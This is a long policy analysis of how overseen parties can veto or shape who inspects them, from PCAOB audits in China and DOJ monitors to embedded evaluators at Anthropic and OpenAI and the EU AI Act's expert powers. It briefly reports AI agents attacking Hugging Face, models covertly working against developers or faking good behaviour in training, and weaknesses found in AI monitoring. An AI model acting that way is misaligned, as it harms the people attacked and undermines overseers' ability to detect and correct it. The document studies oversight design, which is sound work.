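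In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three consecutive years. In 2021 the PCAOB determined that Chinese authorities were preventing it from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. By August 2022 the SEC had identified over 160 Chinese companies that used these firms, according to MFDF's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Reach Agreement on Oversight of Audit Firms* (2022).

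China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. Its published terms were these:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to look at, without consulting Chinese authorities or taking their input, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022).
- Its inspectors would see complete audit papers without redactions and could keep the information they needed.
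- They could interview and take testimony from anyone at the accounting firm who had worked on the audits.
- The PCAOB could pass what it learned to the SEC.

None of these terms concerns which inspectors the PCAOB sends. The PCAOB demanded freedom to choose the firms and audits it inspected, and to question those firms' staff. It does not seem to have demanded a published guarantee about its own staff, perhaps because nobody was publicly disputing its right to pick them. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about objections to named inspectors. It is better evidence about selective access, because sending the strictest inspectors would not have helped if Chinese officials could have kept the PCAOB away from certain audits.

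The two governments described the agreement differently. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said that on paper it allowed "no loopholes and no exceptions" but that the real test would come in practice. China's securities regulator said the two sides would coordinate their plans in advance, the Americans would obtain audit papers through Chinese regulators, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts could be accurate, since the PCAOB might choose an audit freely and then arrange the visit with Chinese officials. But an accountant may be less frank when an official from their own government is in the room.

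The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for about nine weeks that autumn, where they inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. In a statement published by CCH, SEC chair Gary Gensler said afterwards that China had complied with all four terms, "at least in 2022". In December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determination. The following May it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. It said high deficiency rates were not unexpected in first inspections.

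The agreement produced real inspections with critical findings. The threat to cut off Chinese companies' access to American investors was probably the main reason, since more than a decade of negotiation without that threat had achieved much less. Two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as cost and low trading volumes, but leaving would also eventually free them from needing an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect.

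### Experts who examine an opponent's source code

The clearest commercial example of an objection for cause comes from patent and trade secret lawsuits, where one company may have to show its source code to an expert working for its opponent. The expert could later use what they learned to help a competitor, so US courts often issue a protective order that lets the code's owner object to the expert.

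The federal court for the Northern District of California, which hears many disputes between technology companies, publishes a model order. Before an opponent's expert may see a company's code, the model requires the opponent to send the company the expert's name, résumé, current employer, and clients and court testimony from the past five years. The company then has a short period to object in writing and explain its grounds in detail. Orders commonly allow 7 to 14 days. If the company does not object in time, the expert may see the code.

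If the owner objects, the two sides must try to settle the matter. If they fail, the side that wants to use the expert can ask the judge to allow it. The owner must then prove that the risk of harm, even with the order's safeguards, outweighs the opponent's need to show the code to this expert. The judge can consider whether another qualified expert is available who would pose less risk.

Even if nobody objects, the model also excludes any expert who is, was or expects to become an employee of either side or of a competitor of either side. This includes the former and prospective employees whom the wording of AEF-1, the AI evaluation standard, does not cover.

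The owner would find it hard to misuse this procedure because it has to give reasons, and an independent judge can reject them. The opponent also has a strong interest in fighting for a good expert, because it may lose the case without one. An evaluator's employer may have less reason to fight over one member of staff, particularly if it wants the overseen company to invite it back.

An objection delays the side seeking access, because its expert cannot see the code while the objection is pending. Even an unsuccessful objection can take weeks. That may be tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts years, but it could use up a good part of a four-month evaluation of an AI company.

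### Skilled persons in the United Kingdom

British financial regulators can order an independent review of a bank, insurer or other regulated firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A *skilled person*, usually from an accountancy, law or consulting firm, carries out the review, and the regulated firm normally pays.

The regulator can appoint the skilled person itself or require the regulated firm to do so, in which case the regulator must still nominate or approve the person. The firm can therefore suggest candidates and argue against others, but the Act gives it no veto. A firm that thinks the regulator has acted unlawfully can go to court, but this is slow and expensive.

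The grounds for rejecting a candidate mostly protect the regulator from someone too close to the firm. According to HSF Kramer's *UK further thoughts on skilled persons reports* (2013), the regulator considers conflicts of interest and whether a candidate with an existing professional or commercial relationship is detached enough. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also tells its staff to be careful about candidates who have already reported on the matter or worked on it in another role. For example, someone who helped build a firm's computer system may be the wrong person to judge whether it works. The FCA is also wary of using people with earlier involvement when the matter is contentious and could lead to disciplinary action.

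These bars are not absolute, and the FCA accepts in its guidance that someone who has previously advised the firm may sometimes be the most cost-effective choice because they already know the business. That argument is reasonable for a routine check of record-keeping, but much weaker where the reviewer might have to criticise advice that they or their colleagues gave.

When a regulated firm appoints the skilled person, rules in the same chapter of the FCA's handbook require the firm to help that person and to put certain terms in their contract. Those terms require the skilled person to cooperate with the FCA and waive duties of confidentiality that would stop them from giving it relevant information. A firm that gets a sympathetic reviewer appointed therefore cannot also use the contract to stop them from telling the FCA about problems.

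### Corporate monitors in the United States

When the US Justice Department settles a criminal case with a company, it sometimes requires the company to accept a *monitor*, an outsider who checks for a few years whether the company is fixing its problems. The company pays the monitor. It also proposes the candidates, so it has much more influence over the choice than a British firm has under section 166.

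The current procedure for the department's Criminal Division comes from Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025):

1. The company proposes three to five candidates, normally within 20 business days of signing the settlement, and names its first choice.
2. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can reject any or all of them. The company then has another 20 business days to propose replacements.
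3. Prosecutors recommend one candidate to a standing committee, which includes an ethics official and votes on the recommendation.
4. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the committee's decision but cannot choose or veto a monitor alone.
5. The Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision.

The memorandum also requires candidates to certify that they have not worked for or represented the company in the past two years and have no interest in it or relationship with it. The company must certify that it will not employ or be affiliated with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends.

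Although prosecutors have the final say, the company gains a large advantage by proposing candidates first. Suppose 40 people are qualified for a job and the company knows which 20 are more lenient. If it proposes five of those 20, prosecutors can pick the strictest of the five but cannot choose anyone from the stricter half. The company has effectively refused 35 people without naming them or giving a reason. It will not always want to do this, because prosecutors may reject a weak list and a credible monitor could help repair the company's reputation.

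Prosecutors can propose their own candidates only if the company appears unwilling or unable to propose acceptable people and the delay is harming the settlement or the monitorship. Even then, they give the company their list "for consideration". Galeotti does not explain what happens if the company dislikes everyone on it, though refusing them all would be risky for a company under a criminal settlement.

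The department has used its power to reject candidates. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* (2022) reported that department leaders had turned down some of the companies' nominees, adding to delays that had by then reached four months for the mining company Glencore and nine for NatWest Markets. The current memorandum sets a target of 60 business days, or about three months, for the whole process. Each rejected list can use up a third of that time, while the company operates without a monitor.

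The settlement must include a process for replacing the monitor if necessary, and the replacement goes through the same selection procedure. The memorandum gives the company no right to dismiss a monitor for being too strict. But the company receives the monitor's budgets and cost estimates, which prosecutors approve, and it meets the monitor and prosecutors at least twice a year, so it can regularly argue that the work is excessive. Under the department-wide rules in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, monitors should promptly tell prosecutors if the company denies them access to information or staff they need.

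It is not entirely clear how widely the Criminal Division's procedure now applies. In 2026 a new National Fraud Enforcement Division took over much of the work of the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Pledges to Ratchet up Resources*. The department-wide rules still require a selection committee that includes an ethics official, checks for conflicts and approval by the Deputy Attorney General's office, except where a court appoints the monitor. They do not require companies to propose three to five names.

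The procedure has also had little recent use. Tonolli, of the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel, found that none of the Fraud Section's corporate settlements in 2025 included a monitor, while Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One* counted one that year. On either count, a company's best chance of avoiding a strict monitor is now probably to persuade prosecutors that it doesn't need one.

### Financial auditors

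A company listed on a US stock exchange chooses its own auditor. Since 2002 its audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, has made the choice. The committee can dismiss the auditor at any time without a reason, but the company must have an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

The law compensates for this freedom mainly through disclosure. When its auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must file a public notice with the SEC within four business days. The notice has to cover the following:

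- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and whether the audit committee approved the change;
- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports was adverse or qualified, meaning that the auditor did not fully endorse the accounts;
- any disagreement in roughly the past two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not resolved it;
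- certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it could no longer rely on what managers told it.

The company must report serious disagreements even if it later settled them to the auditor's satisfaction. It must also ask the departing auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and it must publish that letter. A company that hides a dispute therefore risks being contradicted publicly by the auditor it dismissed.

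Another rule targets companies that look for an auditor who will approve what the last one would not. If a company consulted the new auditor about a disputed accounting question before hiring it, the company must disclose the consultation and the new auditor's view.

These rules have two important gaps. First, a company does not have to explain why it dismissed its auditor. Most notices report no disagreement, perhaps because serious disputes are rare or because both sides prefer to part quietly. Second, the rules apply only to a change of accounting firm, so a company that persuades its firm to replace the partner in charge of the audit does not have to file this notice. Accounting firms must name the partner for each audit in a PCAOB filing, so outsiders can see that the partner has changed but not why. An early replacement is easier to overlook because partners must rotate off after five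 years anyway.

The second gap matters more for objections to named individuals, because disclosure rules written for the end of a contract would not cover a veto over one member of an evaluator's staff. Experiments with randomly assigned auditors have tested the separate question of whether letting companies choose their auditors weakens audits.

### What a contract could copy

| Regime | Who names the person | What the company can do | Grounds | Who decides |
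|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | The agency | Complain, or appeal against findings | No list for removing an examiner | The agency |
| US resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | Complain | Misconduct or poor performance | NRC managers or the Inspector General |
| PCAOB inspections | The PCAOB | No right to refuse an inspector | None | The PCAOB |
| Experts viewing source code | The opponent in the lawsuit | Object within days | Risk of harm outweighs the need | The judge |
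| UK skilled persons | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | Suggest or argue against candidates | Conflicts, lack of detachment | The regulator |
| US corporate monitors | The company proposes three to five people | Leave out anyone it does not want | None needed for leaving someone out | The Justice Department |
| US financial auditors | The company's audit committee | Dismiss at any time | None needed, but disagreements must be disclosed | The audit committee |

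Compulsion is the main feature that a private contract cannot copy. A bank cannot end its examinations by cancelling an agreement, and a nuclear operator that keeps an inspector waiting can face a government penalty. A company under a criminal settlement may face prosecution if it breaks the terms. An AI company that has volunteered for an evaluation can usually let the contract expire. The threat that worked on China also came from law. Large customers or insurers could create a weaker version by refusing to do business with a company that blocks its evaluators.

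A contract could cover much of the rest without a statute. It could adopt the two-year employment limits for monitors, or require an evaluating organisation to keep an evaluator at work while it investigates a complaint about them, as the NRC generally does. It could also use the source code procedure with an arbitrator instead of a judge. The arbitrator would need to be available within days, and someone other than the overseen company should help choose them.

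Disclosure is also fairly easy to copy. The contract could require the AI company to publish every refusal of a named evaluator within four business days, and let the evaluator publish a reply. This requirement would have to cover individual staff to avoid the gap in the auditor rules, and the evaluator would need permission to describe the dispute despite any confidentiality agreement. Without securities law to back the requirement, a false notice might lead only to a claim for breach of contract, which an evaluator who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to bring.

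In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose applying several of these ideas to AI: disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want policymakers to create a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Companies and evaluators could start using the contract terms and waiting periods on their own. But a company that dislikes the standard terms can look for an evaluator who does not insist on them, unless a regulator, insurer or major customer accepts only audits that follow them.

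## How AI developers choose and approve their outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Each company chose the evaluating organisations itself, and OpenAI must also approve the individual staff that Transluce sends. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest public example of an AI developer's power to refuse an individual evaluator.

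### From pledges to agreements

Outside testers had worked with AI developers for years, but mostly at a distance or in very small numbers. In November 2025 OpenAI described giving testers secure access to early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the models' written reasoning. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

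On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, partly to confirm that a promised slowdown was real. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because its autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

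Anthropic named its first partner within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and SecureBio as evaluators. METR had started to receive employee-like access, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its conclusions.

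METR published its first assessment under this arrangement on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

OpenAI took longer to name its evaluators. On 22 September it published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The names followed on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length:

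- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two also have a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
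- Transluce will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but considers the agreements well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

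### Choosing the organisation

Anthropic has published two main criteria for evaluators, expertise and independence. An expert evaluator should understand how a test can mislead, for example because a model fakes good behaviour during training. An independent one should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them, and an organisation that meets both is still not entitled to a place. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that experts worry about independence for this reason.

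Anthropic and OpenAI mostly picked organisations they already knew. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. One innocent explanation is that a company about to show outsiders its unreleased models will prefer people who have kept its secrets before. But the company also knows from past work what an evaluator asks for and how hard it argues over redactions, which would be very useful to a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator.

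METR's history is some evidence that developers do not simply avoid organisations that find faults. In March a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and in October Anthropic gave METR a much larger role. On 22 October METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR less than four weeks later.

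A company usually wants to hear about a hole in its monitoring, because it can fix the hole and take credit for having looked. It may feel differently about an evaluator who concludes that it should not have trained or released a model at all. METR's return to both companies doesn't show how either would respond to such a conclusion.

Accenture and Goodfire have a greater commercial interest in staying on good terms with AI companies. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic counts this experience as an advantage. But if many of Accenture's clients use Anthropic's models, a damning report could hurt Accenture's sales.

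To Mowshowitz, Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but Goodfire's main readers will still be the people whose training runs it examines.

### Approving the individuals

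Under the terms Transluce published, OpenAI "must review and approve the embedded Transluce staff members" before the pilot begins. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues.

The first part requires prior approval, like the rule for nuclear inspectors, but Transluce mentions no deadline for an answer. Waiting even the 30 days that a state has to reply to the IAEA would use up most of a six-week pilot.

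The second part is ambiguous because "can screen for" might introduce a complete list of grounds or only examples. Suppose Transluce proposes a researcher who once wrote a harsh report about OpenAI. If the list is complete, OpenAI has to connect its refusal to security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. If the grounds are only examples, OpenAI can refuse the researcher because of the report.

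Even a complete list would leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. An "issue related to confidentiality" could mean that someone leaked a document or once argued in public that OpenAI keeps too much secret. The contract would have to define the term to exclude the second meaning.

OpenAI's screening is unlikely to keep out evaluators who are too friendly to OpenAI. That job falls to Transluce's own independence policy.

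Transluce's published terms leave several practical questions open:

- **Reasons.** Transluce does not mention any duty on OpenAI to explain a refusal.
- **Appeal.** Transluce can take disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions" to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. "Other conditions" could include staffing, but it is unclear whether the committee can overturn a refusal. Transluce calls the committee independent, though it still belongs to the overseen party's own governance.
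- **Replacement.** Nothing in the summary covers how fast Transluce may propose someone else, or whether the pilot would run longer to make up for lost time.
- **Disclosure.** Transluce promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It makes no matching promise about people. It does plan to document its working conditions in the final report, and it could include refusals there if the contract allows.
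- **Removal.** OpenAI gives its approval before the pilot, so this clause probably doesn't let it remove someone halfway through. But OpenAI also provides the workspace and the devices, and it could presumably shut a person out in practice.

The full contract may answer some of these questions. Transluce deserves some credit for publishing the clause, since an evaluator that accepted the same condition without disclosing it would look more independent than it was.

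#### Do the other agreements have such a clause?

Transluce's clause is apparently the only public one of its kind, and it is unclear whether the other evaluators have similar clauses. Apollo's summary of its disclosure terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers reports, redactions and information from employees, but not who approves its six staff. Goodfire will embed its own researchers, but the description of its assignment that Mowshowitz quotes does not cover how OpenAI vets them. The quoted terms for METR's work at OpenAI give METR control over its priorities but do not cover its choice of staff.

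OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods", so it has at least some rules about individual assessors. Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators are expertise and independence. No known public clause covers the approval of named staff for METR, SecureBio or Accenture.

Both companies almost certainly check who gets near their unreleased models, whether or not anyone calls this a right of approval.

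### Keeping secrets from rivals

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies also feared that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to a rival. One of them said two measures were under discussion: having company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

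One anonymous source described these proposals, and there is no public confirmation that either company adopted them. OpenAI's cool-off periods may reflect the same worry. Such periods usually require a person to wait before changing jobs.

#### Company staff as observers

An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a file that the evaluator had no reason to open. But employees may be less willing to admit a problem while a colleague is listening. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". If he is right, an observer could hinder the most useful part of an evaluator's work, which is talking to employees.

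Through observation, the company would also learn which evaluators ask awkward questions and which accept the first answer. If it then had to approve the staff for a second round, it could refuse the stricter ones.

#### The bar on working at two companies

The case for barring evaluators from working for competing developers is fairly strong. Someone who studies OpenAI's training methods and then Anthropic's could accidentally reveal a secret, perhaps just by asking a well-informed question.

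A bar on evaluators working with rival developers could apply to organisations or to individuals. METR has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. A bar on organisations would force METR to give one of them up, while a bar on individuals would only require it to send different people to each company. METR is going ahead with both, so the companies have probably either dropped the bar or limited it to individuals.

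Even a bar on individuals working for more than one developer could leave developers with few evaluators to choose from if few people are qualified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people are qualified and that five developers each want a team of six for four months. Without the bar, each developer could consider all 40, but with it, the first four teams would take up 24 people and the fifth developer would have to choose from the remaining 16.

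That is still enough to fill every team. A cool-off period can change this. If evaluators must wait four months before moving to a different developer, each placement ties up a person for eight months instead of four. In general:

people needed = places × (length of placement + length of cool-off) ÷ length of placement

Keeping 30 places filled would then take 60 people, 20 more than exist in the example. With a one-year cooling-off period, it would take 120.

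These figures assume that evaluators move to a different developer after each placement. Evaluators could avoid the wait by returning to the same developer, and many probably would. A rule meant to protect secrets would then make each evaluator depend on one company for work and keep them among the same colleagues for longer. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, already calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

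The pool is also smaller for any particular task. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team role for role. If only six of the 40 people understand large-scale reinforcement learning and each of the five developers needs one of them, one person is left over. A developer that refuses its first nominee gets that sixth person, and if it refuses again, nobody is available for that part of the evaluation. The power to refuse therefore does more damage when a two-company bar is in force.

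The number of qualified people is unknown, but the field is small enough that they often have ties to the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models. Stricter rules on past work might have excluded both, making the evaluations more independent but leaving them without people who knew the company well.

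More money should enlarge the pool of evaluators over time. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the planned investment by Anthropic and Accenture is far larger. But training evaluators takes time, and some of the best candidates will prefer to work for the developers.

### The open letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei's proposal. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, also signed, as did staff members of METR and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. They set out five minimum conditions:

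1. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it. Payment must not depend on the findings.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
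4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

None of the conditions mentions vetoes over named staff, but two are relevant. The condition on openness about terms would require publishing a clause like Transluce's, and the condition on retaliation should cover refusing someone because of an unflattering report.

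The first condition is the most likely to affect which organisations a developer can pick. Accenture might fail it, depending on how much other business it does with Anthropic. Goodfire might also fail it if its work for OpenAI amounts to a commercial service.

AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

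Section 2.2 of AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman quotes, comes closest to addressing a veto. It requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Whether approving staff counts as organisational control is debatable. A developer that checks six people for security and accepts them all is probably not controlling the evaluator, but one that rejects half the proposed team is deciding who does the evaluator's work, which is normally a manager's job.

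Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. These disclosures would help readers spot an evaluator with ties to the developer, but would not reveal whom the developer refused. Bak-Coleman's criticisms of the standard concern employment, competitors, personal ties, donors and future access, but not a veto over individuals. Neither of the quoted provisions expressly covers such a veto.

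### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot keep the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current findings. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator worries that anything less than a glowing report will rule him out for both a job at the company and its next evaluation, so he writes a favourable one. The company has not refused or threatened anyone, so there is nothing to appeal.

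A similar incentive exists in the current pilots. Transluce will write its first report while the terms of its larger 2027 assessment are still undecided. METR has only a preliminary agreement for its second project at OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time", so all four assessors have possible future work to lose.

One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures. METR could still truthfully answer no to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment.

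None of this shows that Transluce or METR has softened a finding. Neither seems to need OpenAI's money, since Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot and METR has raised large sums elsewhere. Both would also be much less useful to the public, and probably to the developers, if people stopped believing their reports.

But only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so secure funding from donors removes just part of the pressure on the evaluator. The open letter's condition on retaliation also does not require a company to renew an agreement. A developer could reduce that pressure by committing to several rounds of access before the first report appears.

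The AI Evaluator Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the objection, but Bak-Coleman published it only on 3 December. METR's record is probably the best answer available. METR found weaknesses at both companies, and both gave it more work. It is therefore hard to believe that every criticism ends a relationship, but an evaluator could still reasonably fear that some kinds would.

### Has a developer refused an evaluator for being too strict?

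No AI developer is publicly known to have refused a named evaluator for being too strict. There is also no public sign that OpenAI has rejected any member of Transluce's team.

This is weak evidence that such refusals don't happen. The agreements are only weeks old, and Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December. Transluce may also have proposed only people it expected OpenAI to accept, in which case the clause would have affected the team without OpenAI refusing anyone.

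A developer's refusal might also stay secret. Iran's refusals became public because the IAEA announced them and reported them to its member states. Transluce has not promised to publish refusals of its staff, and an evaluator that hopes for a larger project next year has some reason not to complain. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around mid-January 2027, and the report that follows will be an early chance to see whether an evaluator will disclose how a developer used a clause that lets it refuse staff.

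## When governments choose who evaluates AI developers

Most official schemes for evaluating AI models still leave the developer to hire the evaluator. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can send experts it has chosen itself. The main instruments in Europe and the United States are these:

| Instrument | Legal status | Who picks the evaluator | What the developer can do about a particular person |
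|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law, in force | The Commission | Submit reasons against an appointed expert |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code that supports the AI Act | The developer | Not hire them |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | Not hire their firm |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | The developer, in some cases from a licensed pool | Not hire their organisation |
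| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | The developer | Not hire their organisation |

### The European Commission's own experts

Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the information the Commission has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The power took effect on 2 August 2026.

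The Commission can evaluate AI developers itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 68 of the Act requires these experts to have expertise in AI, be independent from AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can find experts in several ways:

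- It can publish an open call with selection criteria. It can also build a standing list from the call and later pick people from the list without another competition.
- It can directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to PulseAugur's *EU AI Act establishes expert panels and releases content labeling code*.
- It can use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

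The developer has no formal role in any of these.

Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment. They must also commit to keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

#### What a developer can do about an expert

A developer can send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that an appointed expert does not meet the criteria. If the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, the Commission "may" end the appointment, but the regulation does not require it to. This is an objection for cause with a very high standard of proof, and the body that appointed the expert decides it.

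If the Commission appointed a researcher who had once called for the developer's models to be withdrawn, the developer could argue that this person is not objective, but a strong opinion is hardly unequivocal proof of that. The developer would have a much better case against someone who owns part of a rival, because experts must be independent of every developer, not only the one under evaluation.

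Unlike the IAEA's rules, the regulation does not suspend an expert while the Commission considers the developer's observations. It also sets no deadline for the developer to complain or for the Commission to answer. A developer could perhaps raise the matter again in court if the Commission later fined it, but by then the evaluation would be over.

This procedure is poorly suited to a developer's fear of leaks, because confidentiality is not among the criteria that observations can address. The Commission can separately remove an expert who fails to protect secrets, and a developer is free to report such a failure. But a developer that merely distrusts a careful expert has no formal ground for complaint. The removal clause also mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, when the right to submit them is in paragraph 5, though this probably makes no practical difference.

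#### Powers that support the appointment

The Commission can demand all the access that a developer's own employees have, including to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn which evaluators are strict.

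The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. The Commission's experts may therefore have no power to examine the unreleased models that embedded evaluators examine at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Are the Commission's independence tests too weak?

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months.

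Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, found an earlier draft of the regulation weaker than the rules of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five. The draft covered contracts but left out research grants, free computing access and seats on advisory boards. It also did not require experts to declare their interests.

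The Commission added the declaration to the final text but did not adopt Uuk's proposal to bar experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an evaluation. An expert could therefore evaluate a company in June and join it in July. The company is unlikely to object, so the Commission itself would have to notice the problem.

Strict rules on past ties would also make experienced evaluators harder to appoint. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing METR to evaluate any developer. As developers admit more evaluators, fewer experienced organisations will count as independent under such rules. A developer could even try to disqualify an evaluator it feared by giving it a small contract.

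The Commission can appoint such an evaluator anyway, because it only has to take contracts into account. Uuk criticised this loose wording, but it would help the Commission resist that tactic. Uuk also accepted that very few people are qualified, and proposed letting experts move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028. That seems sensible if the alternative is an independent expert who doesn't understand the model.

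### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose their own evaluators. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

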